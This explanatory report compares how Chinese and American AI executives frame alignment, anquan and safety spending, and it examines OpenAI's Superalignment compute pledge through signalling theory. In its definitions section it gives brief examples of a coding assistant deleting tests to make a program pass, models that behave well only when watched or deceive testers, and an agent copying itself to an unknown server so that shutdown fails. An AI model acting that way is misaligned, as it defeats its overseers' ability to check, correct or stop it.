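# How Chinese and American AI executives talk about alignment research and safety spending

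## What alignment, interpretability and anquan mean

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing harm. The leading AI companies in the United States and China all claim to do it, but their executives have tended to describe it differently. Since 2023, American chief executives have mostly presented it as the research problem of making a very capable model do what people intend and finding out what is happening inside it. Chinese executives have more often spoken of lawful content, regulatory compliance and keeping the technology "safe and controllable".

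The English word "safety" can refer to either kind of work. In 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told the Senate Judiciary Committee of concerns that a sufficiently powerful AI "could be a threat to humanity as a whole". *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) includes the passage in its collection of statements from the two countries. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a joint pledge. The English version, which the China Media Project has examined, uses the phrase "AI safety and security" where the Chinese title has the single word anquan (安全). Amodei was talking about what an AI system might do, but a reader cannot tell from the pledge's title alone whether the signatories meant that, hacking, or text that Chinese censors forbid.

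Twelve companies account for most of the statements and decisions at issue:

- OpenAI, in San Francisco, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Sam Altman runs it.
- Anthropic makes the Claude models. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021.
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, released its Llama models with open weights, meaning that anyone could download, run and modify them.
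- xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and makes Grok.
- DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023, makes open-weight models such as R1.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models.
- ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot.
- Tencent, the owner of WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models.
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up that Yang Zhilin co-founded, makes the Kimi models.
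- Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models.
- MiniMax is a Shanghai start-up that makes language and video models.

### Alignment and related terms

Alignment means making a model's behaviour match what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. A coding assistant that gets a failing program to "pass" by deleting the tests is misaligned, even though it did what the user literally asked. Unobserved behaviour is the hard part, because a model that behaves well only when observed will look aligned in an ordinary test.

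The most common technique is preference training. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and human raters (or another model) choose the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). If A scores 2 points higher than B, raters should prefer A about 88% of the time. The developer then adjusts the main model to produce higher-scoring answers. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the raters' choices. If raters keep preferring answers that admit uncertainty over confident guesses, the model will admit uncertainty more often.

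Preference training works the same way whatever the raters prefer. A company can use it to stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent or from discussing Taiwan's elections. The training also rewards what looks good to a rater, which may differ from what is good.

Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. A researcher might find a pattern of activity that appears whenever a model is about to give a false answer, suppress the pattern, and see whether the false answers stop. Such a method could help with alignment by revealing problems inside a model that don't show in its behaviour. American chief executives talk about interpretability most, but Chinese researchers publish on it too. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), a podcast report on a two-week visit, discusses several of their papers.

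Frontier risk means large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of human control. For example, a model would pose a frontier risk if it could guide someone without laboratory training through making a dangerous virus. The governments of both the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which places particular safety risks "at the frontier of AI" and mentions problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent".

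Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, an agent might copy itself to a server its operators don't know about, so that switching off the original no longer stops it. Wasil and Durgin found both Chinese and American experts who worried about this. They quote a 2024 document in which TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, tells companies to be cautious with any model that can deceive humans, self-replicate or self-modify. In the same document, the committee tells companies to suspend any user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day.

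Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and most of the Chinese speakers they quote are professors or officials. Their collection shows that the ideas were circulating in China by 2024, but not how much weight any chief executive gave them.

### Anquan

English speakers in the technology industry usually use "safety" to mean protection against unintended harm and "security" to mean protection against an adversary. The Chinese word anquan covers both, and in policy writing it has a broader meaning than the two English words combined.

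An early white paper on AI anquan from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, covers risks ranging from software vulnerabilities and biased training data to unemployment and threats to the political system (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2019). It also includes useful applications of AI under AI anquan, such as censoring harmful content and monitoring public opinion. An American executive would be unlikely to list job losses under AI security or opinion monitoring under AI safety.

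CAICT's later tests of language models are just as varied. Its first AI anquan benchmark, from April 2024, had categories for "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's translation newsletter, ChinAI. Those categories are close to what American researchers call alignment. In another test, described in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model writes before answering. They found sensitive categories in 6% of cases and called this a new kind of "content security risk". Content security (内容安全) means keeping a service's outputs free of material that Chinese law or censors forbid.

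In an example of content security from the China Media Project, researcher Alex Colville asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programmes and replied with statements about the government's support for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some and praised official initiatives. The question raised no safety issue in the American sense, but a Chinese compliance officer could regard the Zhipu and DeepSeek answers as the safest available.

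Translators deal with anquan in several ways. Ding writes "safety/security" and leaves the choice to the reader. Companies often use both words, as the December 2024 pledge does. In *AI for All*, the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer ZTE offers customers "safety and security". When both appear, an English reader may count two promises where the Chinese text has one word. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, a commentary on Xi's July 2026 address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Sheehan (2026) observes that Chinese policy documents switch between the two words without much consistency. The official English version of Xi's speech has "secure and controllable" in one passage and "safe, secure and controllable" in another.

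### One title, two translations

The companies' own title for their December 2024 pledge is 人工智能安全承诺, which combines the words for "artificial intelligence", anquan and "commitments". "AI Safety Commitments" and "AI Security Commitments" are both correct translations. An American reader would expect the first to cover tests for dangerous capabilities and plans for keeping a model under control, while the second suggests protection against intruders and misuse. Nothing in the title's wording or grammar shows who or what needs protecting, or from what.

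Two analysts looked at the context and reached different conclusions. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, whose article Colville discusses, took the pledge as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers agreed on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risks. Colville pointed out that ten of the seventeen signatories had contributed to a national standard, then in preparation, that put political content first. Both the pledge and the standard mention red-teaming, which means attacking one's own model with difficult prompts to find its failures. But the standard requires companies to draw those prompts from a bank of at least 2,000 questions about listed risks, the first of which is violations of "core socialist values".

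Colville's evidence is good on what the companies have to do but weaker on what they meant by a separate pledge. A company can run a censorship test because the law requires it and a biological weapons test because its researchers are worried. Evidence of tests of the second kind would support Singer's reading, but the shared word does not.

Anquan is easier to interpret in the standard itself, which gives more context. The standard's title, 网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求, contains the word twice. The first is part of 网络安全, a fixed compound that can only be translated as "cybersecurity". The second follows the word for "service", and English versions translate it differently. The Chinese drafters' own English title has "Basic security requirements". *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, uses "Basic Safety Requirements" because,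 it explains, the drafters were mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage.

Three details bear on that choice:

- **The services in question.** The standard is aimed mainly at services able to shape public opinion or mobilise society.
- **The pass mark.** At least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must be free of the 31 listed risks.
- **The engineering clauses.** Developers must also audit their code for vulnerabilities and inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker could use.

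The last of these is security in the ordinary English sense, and CSET's translators switch to "security" for passages about protecting data. The first two concern content. "Safety" is probably the less misleading English word for the title, but the distinction between accident and sabotage does not fit everything the standard covers. A model that accurately describes Taiwan's move to democracy has neither malfunctioned nor come under attack, yet its answer could still count as a failure under the standard. "Content security" is a better term for the parts about content. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax are listed among the drafting organisations, so their staff know this use of the word well.

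The same approach works for an executive's sentence. If the speaker then mentions registration with regulators, illegal information or the protection of minors, anquan means content security and compliance. Talk of intrusions, leaks and vulnerabilities points to security, and talk of deception, self-replication or human control points to what Amodei meant. It also matters whether the speaker applies anquan to a service or to a model. Cognitive Revolution explains that Chinese regulation applies mainly to services, on the assumption that the public will use very large models through a business. American researchers more often consider what anyone could do with an open-weight model. A Chinese company can therefore have a compliant service and say nothing about the weights it has published.

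### Safe and controllable

Executives and officials often add kekong (可控, "controllable") to anquan to form the phrase anquan kekong (安全可控), translated into English as "safe and controllable" or "secure and controllable". The phrase has three main senses, and the oldest has nothing to do with how AI behaves.

The oldest sense is domestic control of supply. On 3 September 2014, China's banking regulator and three other government bodies issued opinions on banks' use of "secure and controllable" information technology (安全可控 in the Chinese title), according to Mondaq's *International IT Companies Face Continuing Headwinds in China*. An implementing guide followed that December. Akin Gump's *USTR Report Highlights Trade Concerns with China’s Banking Opinions* (2015) said the rules appeared to require suppliers to disclose source code to the authorities, use Chinese-owned or Chinese-controlled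 intellectual property, and set up service and research centres in China. Banks were to make 75% of their technology "secure and controllable" by 2019.

Chen, Han and Zhang, lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, write that foreign suppliers saw this as a way of pushing them out, and that the dispute reached Barack Obama and Xi Jinping. A Chinese author of cloud computing standards told China Daily (2015) that the purpose was to protect national security, not to oust foreign firms. Both can be true, because a government that distrusts foreign equipment on security grounds will buy less of it. In both accounts, "controllable" described the equipment and its supplier.

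This sense carried over into AI. In its 2018 white paper, which DigiChina translated in 2019, CAICT called for "secure and controllable" development of sensors, chips and basic algorithms to end China's dependence on foreign suppliers. Xi used a related phrase, "independent and controllable", when he called for a Chinese ecosystem of AI hardware and software in April 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a chronology by MERICS, a German research institute on China.

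In the second sense, a service is "controllable" when the company can filter, correct and withdraw its outputs. Sheehan notes that China's first technical document on "emergency response" for generative AI dealt primarily with content risks, though a foreign safety researcher might take the phrase to mean a plan for a rogue system. CAICT has also used "controllable" as a risk grade. In July 2025 it published results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. According to ChinAI, one model posed "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high.

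The third sense is human control of a system, and it is the closest to the American debate. Sheehan traces the standard wording, that AI should always remain under human control, to ethical norms from 2021. The wording reappeared in China's Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and in Xi's 2026 speech. Hong Yanqing, a professor of cybersecurity at the Beijing Institute of Technology, applied "controllable" in this sense to a Chinese governance framework. As China Daily summarised his commentary, AI must stay "safe, reliable and controllable" to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival.

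Sheehan adds that "loss of control" can also refer more narrowly to an AI-powered industrial system going wrong, so he warns against assuming that Xi always uses the phrase to mean loss of human control. Some listeners suspect that Xi means loss of social control by the Communist Party. Cognitive Revolution calls that reading incomplete rather than wrong, which seems fair because Xi's speech also refers explicitly to human control.

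The senses differ in whether the speaker wants to control a supply chain, a service's answers, or a system that acts by itself. Sometimes a speaker means more than one. A cloud company that advertises a "safe and controllable" model to a state bank may mean that the model runs on Chinese chips, gives filtered answers and has a working off switch, and the company has no commercial reason to distinguish between these meanings.

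### Duiqi

Duiqi (对齐) literally means to line things up. It is the standard Chinese translation of "alignment", and it was also office slang in Chinese internet companies. Yi's *The Dilemma of Corporate Jargon* defines the slang as making sure both parties work from the same information, and gives 我们对齐一下 ("Let's get aligned") as the usual phrase. One employee in the article heard that her team had to "align the water level" and took it literally, but her boss wanted them to share data.

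Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, criticized this vocabulary in a speech to staff on 30 March 2021, which the company published. He read out a paragraph he had assembled from ByteDance's own meeting documents, full of terms like "empowerment" and "closed loops", and said that many important decisions did not need such complicated descriptions. Duiqi was not in his paragraph, but it belongs to the same office jargon. When a manager at a Chinese AI company says that two teams must duiqi, the manager most likely means that they should meet.

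Engineers use duiqi to mean the stage after a model's initial training, when developers fine-tune it on example answers and then apply preference training. The national standard, issued in April 2025 with DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax among its drafters, describes this kind of work without relying on the term. It suggests "safety fine-tuning" on specially labelled data and calls for developers to make a model's answers better match what users intend. A company can do a lot of duiqi in this sense just to make its chatbot useful and legal.

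A third use concerns values. CAICT's 2025 report on AI anquan, which had one author from the AI Industry Alliance, a trade body, lists "value alignment lapses" (价值对齐失效) among the unknown risks of fast-growing capabilities. That is close to the English meaning of alignment. The difficulty is whose values a model should have. Xi referred to "humanity's common values" in his 2026 speech, while the national standard has developers test for violations of core socialist values. Preference training can make a model conform to values the state prescribes. This is a kind of alignment, but it does not establish whether the model would deceive its developers.

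Cognitive Revolution reports that Chinese safety researchers favour corrigibility, meaning that a model follows clear rules and accepts correction, over trying to give a model a good character of its own. The host asked whether anyone was working on alignment based on Confucian ethics and found nobody. One professor told him that people of his own generation were all engineers and had not studied philosophy.

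The last term, chaoji duiqi (超级对齐), is a direct translation of "superalignment", the name OpenAI gave in July 2023 to a team working on how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It is the least ambiguous of the four terms because it has no separate meaning in office jargon and no regulator uses it for content rules. When a company uses plain duiqi, readers need context to tell whether it means a research programme, a stage of product development or a conversation between two departments.

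## How a costly safety commitment differs from a cheap one

Even when a listener knows what an executive means by "alignment" or anquan, they have to decide whether to believe the executive. Executives know far more than the public about their companies' budgets, test results and plans, and they usually gain from sounding responsible. There are two good reasons to believe them: they would gain nothing by misleading the listener, or they have made a sacrifice that an insincere executive would not make.

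### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that carries no penalty for the speaker if it is false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the standard economic analysis. In its model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message about it, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. If their interests differ somewhat, the sender can credibly give a range that contains the truth, but not the exact truth.

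Suppose a lab knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, while a regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. The regulator wants restrictions that match the danger, and the lab always wants them 0.1 lower. If the regulator believed exact figures, a lab with a model at 0.8 would report 0.7. The regulator can work this out, so exact figures aren't credible.

The regulator can still believe two vaguer messages. The lab says "low risk" when the danger is below 0.7, and the regulator sets restrictions at 0.35, the middle of that range. Above 0.7, the lab says "high risk" and the regulator sets restrictions at 0.85. A lab with a model whose danger is 0.8 would like restrictions of 0.7, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it has no reason to lie. But if the lab wanted restrictions at least 0.25 below what the regulator wanted, the regulator would learn nothing even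 from these two messages.

When both sides want the same thing, cheap talk can convey everything the sender knows. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* lecture notes contrast this with situations where one side's gain is always the other's loss, and messages are no more useful than babbling. A lab that warns its cloud provider about intruders copying its models has no motive to mislead, so the provider can reasonably act on the warning. But the same lab has a motive to exaggerate its caution to legislators who are deciding whether to regulate it.

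### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act too expensive to be worth imitating for someone who does not hold the priority it expresses. The theory began when Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer could tell productive applicants from unproductive ones before seeing them work.

In his example, one group of workers produces 1 and the other produces 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, counting effort as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. After subtracting the cost of 1.5 units, a less productive worker would have 0.5 left and a more productive worker would have 1.25. Either could get 1 without education, so only the more productive workers gain by getting it. The employer can then identify them by their education, even though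 it taught them nothing useful.

Employers can infer a quality from education only if the net cost of education is lower for people who have that quality. If the cost were the same for everyone, people with and without it would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing, however expensive the education was.

AI labs can differ in what they value. Suppose that delaying a model costs any lab 6 units, mostly in lost sales, and that being believed when it says it cares about safety is worth 4. Reducing risk through the delay is worth another 4 to a careful lab and nothing to an indifferent one.

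| Action | Careful lab | Indifferent lab |
|---|---|---|
| Delay, when being believed is worth 4 | 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 | 4 − 6 = −2 |
| Press statement, if people believe it | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Delay, when being believed is worth 7 | 7 + 4 − 6 = 5 | 7 − 6 = 1 |

In the first case, only the careful lab delays, so an observer can tell the two labs apart. Both labs would make the press statement because it requires no sacrifice, so an observer should not believe either lab based on the statement alone.

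The delay stops working as a signal if being believed becomes worth 7, perhaps because large customers start to insist on a supplier with a reputation for safety. The indifferent lab now gains 1 by delaying, so both labs delay. A delay separates the two labs only if it costs more than being believed is worth, but less than the combined value of being believed and avoiding the risk. That range was 4 to 8 at first and is now 7 to 11.

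A careful lab may also release without delay. If competition raised the cost of delay to 9 while being believed was still worth 4, the careful lab would lose 1 by waiting, so it would release when the others did. A release under heavy competition is therefore weak evidence that a lab does not care about the risk.

### Four kinds of cost

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 CSET paper by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, applies signalling theory to AI. Its four kinds of signal come from the political scientist Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which classifies costs by when they arise and whether they depend on what happens next.

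| | Cost arises whatever happens next | Cost depends on what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| **Now** | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| **Later** | Instalment costs | Tied hands |

A company ties its hands by making a promise that would be costly to break. One of CSET's examples is a public commitment to test and evaluate AI models. Announcing it costs little, but a company that then skips the tests may lose customers, staff or the trust of regulators.

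A company can't recover sunk costs, whatever it does next. CSET's example is large investments in facilities for testing AI. A lab that builds a secure site to test its models for hacking ability can't get the construction money back if it later changes its mind.

Instalment costs arise in the future, as with continuing checks on AI systems or tools that account for chip use in data centres. Some are unavoidable, but Quek notes that a sender may be able to avoid others. A company that promises to fund fifty safety researchers for five years could dismiss them in the second year. Such a promise may also need to tie the company's hands, for example through a contract with a penalty for stopping early.

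A company pays reducible costs up front but can recover some of the money later. CSET gives investment in more interpretable models as an example. Interpretability research takes people away from product work, but the company may recover some of the cost if the research helps it find faults or sell to banks that want explanations for a model's decisions.

Quek ran experiments on how credible people find all four kinds of signal. Tied hands, sunk costs and instalment costs made a signal more credible than a costless one only when the costs were high. Reducible costs made it more credible even when they were low. This might help to explain why interpretability is a persuasive subject for a chief executive, but the experiments measured what people believed, not whether the sender was sincere.

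CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender loses something if it backs down. This fits tied hands well but doesn't cover everything on CSET's list of four kinds of signal, because a company bears a sunk cost whether it backs down or not. The question from the delay example, whether an indifferent lab would have found the act worthwhile, works for all four.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner used OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of private companies sending signals. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, describing the model's risks and the tests it had undergone. All three thought that researchers had received the card well, but that it had been less successful as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the effects of ChatGPT's release overshadowed it. ChatGPT had come out four months earlier and alarmed competitors, and Google had responded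 with a "green lane" to get products through review faster.

"Decoding Intentions", a 2023 paper from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, judged Anthropic more favourably than OpenAI. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. The paper classified the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost and concluded that the delay had made its commitment to safety more credible.

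Toner was on the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI from 2021 until late 2023, when she resigned after helping to remove Altman briefly as chief executive, according to Fortune (2024). A reader might attribute her comparison to inside knowledge or to a dispute with Altman. Either way, the conclusion about Anthropic depends on how much it gave up by delaying. It gave up a lot if Claude was ready to sell and customers were waiting, but much less if it lacked the staff or servers to run a popular product. In that case, a company indifferent to safety might have waited too.

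A signal that was convincing when a company sent it can become less convincing later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It identifies two difficulties. The gains from breaking a promise may grow until they exceed any penalty (the power shift problem), and the people in charge, or their aims, may change (the type shift problem).

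Companies face the same two problems as governments in making credible promises. If breaking a safety promise would lose a lab 6 units of value in reputation, the promise is credible while the lab could gain only 5 by breaking it, but not once a more capable model could earn it 20. A founder's sincere promise may also mean little to a successor, or to the same founder after several years of competition.

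The penalty for breaking a promise also depends on whether anyone imposes it. Anthropic amended its core safety pledge in 2026, and AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* includes criticism from Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist. She said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. Such criticism hurts a company's reputation, but it is a serious penalty only if customers, investors or employees act on it. If Khlaaf is right about the marketing, Anthropic's reputation for safety was also worth money, which would have given companies indifferent to safety more reason to imitate careful ones.

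### Evidence for each kind of commitment

Most safety commitments by AI companies take one of five forms. Each can be expensive, but announcements rarely include enough information to show that a particular commitment was.

| Commitment | What it can cost | Evidence that the company kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Salaries, and researchers who could have worked on products | Staff numbers before the announcement and a year later; who left and why; a launch that the team delayed or changed |
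| Pledge of computing power | Chips that the company could have used for products | A stated amount, baseline and deadline; usage records; confirmation from the team or an auditor |
| Published safety research | Researchers' time, and the exposure of faults or useful methods | Enough code, data and detail for outsiders to repeat the work; unflattering results; use of the findings in the company's own models |
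| Release limit | Lost sales, users or influence | Proof that the model was ready; a list of who had access; the dates and reasons for starting and ending the limit |
| Outside audit | Fees, delay and the risk of a bad result | The auditor's identity, funding and access; completion before release; a report that the company could not edit; changes it made in response |

A company can announce a safety team by giving existing employees new titles, so the announcement is close to cheap talk. The commitment becomes more costly if the company keeps hiring for the team and lets it interfere with a profitable launch. Surveys can provide some of the evidence for this. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, has nine survey questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams, and six on outside testing before release. The answers are still companies'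 statements about themselves, but an employee can contradict a specific answer more easily than a general claim to care about safety. The survey also includes sixteen questions on whistleblowing policies, which bear on whether an employee could safely contradict the company.

A pledge of a percentage of computing power means little unless the total is specified. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power and pledges 20% of that to safety research. If it later has 1,000 units, the same pledge takes up 2% of the total. In 2023, OpenAI pledged its superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, so the share this took up depended on how fast the company grew, as well as on whether it delivered the chips. If a pledge is spread over several years, the company may also be able to stop partway through.

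A published paper shows that someone did the research, which an announcement alone cannot do. How strongly it signals a commitment to safety depends on what else the company gained from the work. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is useful to customers, so a lab indifferent to safety might also fund it. A lab has less commercial reason to publish evidence that its own model deceives testers, although even that can attract attention to the model's capabilities.

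Outsiders also need to be able to check the results. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Simula could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's document. Some depended on internal testing systems, very large computing budgets or settings the public cannot use. Similar practices were common at other leading companies, and Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about model comparisons and the possibility that a model had seen test questions during training.

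**Release limits.** Giving up sales of a finished product can be very expensive, and a company indifferent to safety would normally avoid it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because of its hacking ability. *The Deferral Trap*, from CPPPE, a University of Maryland centre, describes how Anthropic instead gave selected technology partners access so that defenders could prepare before others had similar capabilities. The decision limited the model's market, but it also advertised the model as unusually powerful. Calculating the net cost would require knowing what the partners paid and how many other customers Anthropic could have served. The pauses by American labs later in 2026 raise the same question about what each lab gave up.

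The cost of a safety commitment also depends on the company's business. Anthropic does not publish its models' weights, so a promise to withhold them would cost it almost nothing. The same promise would be costly for DeepSeek, which built its reputation on open-weight models. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that companies may think about costs differently from governments or from companies in other countries. Withholding weights is also easier to reverse than releasing them, because a company can publish weights at any time but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

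An outside audit can make a company's claim verifiable. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk, in which a speaker can lie freely, from verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie about it. If the public knows that an independent auditor has tested a model and the company refuses to publish the result, people can reasonably suspect that the result was bad. They can't draw that conclusion if the company kept the audit secret. If the company chose the tests or could edit the report, a favourable result is weak evidence about any problems it preferred to leave out.

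### Rules that bind every company

A company can spend a lot to obey a rule without revealing much about its priorities. If a test is required to stay in business, a careful company and an indifferent one will both run it. Spence described the same pattern in hiring. Suppose half the applicants are more productive than the rest, and the employer pays 1.5, their average output, to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Both groups will get the education, because even the less productive workers have 1.1 left after paying for it, more than the 1 they would earn without it. The employer then can't use education to identify the productive workers, even though every applicant has paid for it.

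The Chinese standard for generative AI services sets the same 90% pass mark for every company. Meeting it shows that a developer can satisfy regulators, but not whether the developer would have run the tests voluntarily or worries about risks the standard doesn't list. The same goes for an American company that publishes a safety document because a law requires it. Such rules may still reduce harm, since a compulsory test can find a dangerous fault as well as a voluntary one.

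CSET classifies licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms as sunk costs. A government that introduces such a requirement can signal its own priorities by accepting the political and economic costs, but a company that complies shows only that it prefers compliance to the penalty.

Doing more than the law requires can be evidence that a company is concerned about safety. If the law requires only content tests and a company also pays for a biological weapons test, the legal requirement does not explain the extra expense. But a company that scores 99% where the pass mark is 90% may only want a margin in case the regulator's sample is harsher than its own. Better evidence is extra work that the regulator does not reward, that customers have not asked for, and that the company continues after finding a problem serious enough to delay a product.

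## 2023 to early 2026: American promises of alignment teams and computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, over four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Within eleven months Sutskever and Leike had resigned, OpenAI had disbanded the team, and people familiar with its work had said that it never received most of the promised computing power.

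### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the Superalignment team four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Preference training depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one, so OpenAI expected it to fail once models did work that people could not judge.

The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. The team would first use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems on tasks too difficult for people to check. It would then automatically search the resulting models for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in their internal computations. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

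OpenAI added in a footnote that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. Outsiders would have helped judge whether the research had succeeded, but they had no similar role in judging whether OpenAI kept its computing pledge.

OpenAI also described the pledge in two ways in the announcement. Near the top, it said it was starting a team and dedicating the computing power "to this effort", which sounds like a budget for one team. Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, called the team its "chief basic research bet", and said it expected many other teams to contribute. This second version could cover work elsewhere in the company.

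In both versions, "to date" limited the base to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. "Secured" was less clear. It could mean only chips already running, or also chips that suppliers had agreed to deliver later, which would make the base larger.

The timing was vague too. In May 2024, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, quoted a source who said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the rest in the fourth year.

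Suppose OpenAI could use 100 units of computing power in the first year and tripled its capacity every year after that. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the different readings matter:

| Year | Total | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | Most in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 1 (1%) |
| 2 | 300 | 20 (6.7%) | 5 (1.7%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| 3 | 900 | 20 (2.2%) | 5 (0.6%) | 1 (0.1%) |
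| 4 | 2,700 | 20 (0.7%) | 5 (0.2%) | 17 (0.6%) |
| All four | 4,000 | 80 (2%) | 20 (0.5%) | 20 (0.5%) |

A fifth of all the computing power OpenAI used over the four years would be 800 units, ten times the most generous reading in the table and forty times the other two. But many people, including five US senators who later wrote to the company about it, understood the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

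### What the team received

The team ran into trouble in November 2023, when Sutskever, who sat on the board, voted to dismiss Altman. Altman returned after staff rebelled. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, though he didn't formally leave the company until May 2024. Leike announced his resignation days later, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

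Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set its computing budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. The sources said management routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

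The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares. They disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it became worse after the attempt to remove Altman, when the team lost the one leader with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another said it had existed from the start. The shortage itself is well supported, because Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

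The size of the shortage is less certain. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received only about 1% or 2% of the computing power, on the oldest hardware. This fits the earlier account, but it would also fit the last column of the table, in which OpenAI uses almost nothing at first and catches up in the fourth year. Under that schedule, OpenAI could give the team very little computing power, close it and still have until July 2027 to keep its promise.

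In a letter of 22 July 2024, US senators asked Altman what steps OpenAI was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research or, if it no longer planned to, what percentage it was dedicating. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would uphold the promise over multiple years, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He also wrote that the commitment had always applied to safety efforts across the company rather than to one team. The reported passage gave no figure for the computing power used so far.

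OpenAI said in its 2023 announcement that many teams would contribute, which partly supports Kwon. But it promised the computing power for superintelligence alignment, and it described making current models such as ChatGPT safer as separate work already under way. If OpenAI later counted that work towards the 20%, it was keeping a much easier promise than the one it had made.

Outsiders couldn't check the pledge because OpenAI didn't publish the size of the base, a definition of qualifying work or a yearly total. Only employees could, and their exit agreements discouraged them from speaking. Kahn reports that OpenAI's terms let it take back the vested shares of former staff who criticised it. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it. In his letter to the senators, Kwon promised not to enforce the non-disparagement agreements.

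Fortune (2024) reported that several more safety researchers had left OpenAI by August 2024, including Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and the co-founder John Schulman. People leave companies for many reasons, so the departures alone don't show what these researchers thought of OpenAI's safety work. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit in April 2024, told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership".

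### OpenAI's later teams and money

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike by promising to "keep elevating" safety work as models improved. They emphasized testing models under development over theoretical work on controlling much more powerful ones, which suited a company with products to release. They did not give a new figure for the resources that safety work would receive.

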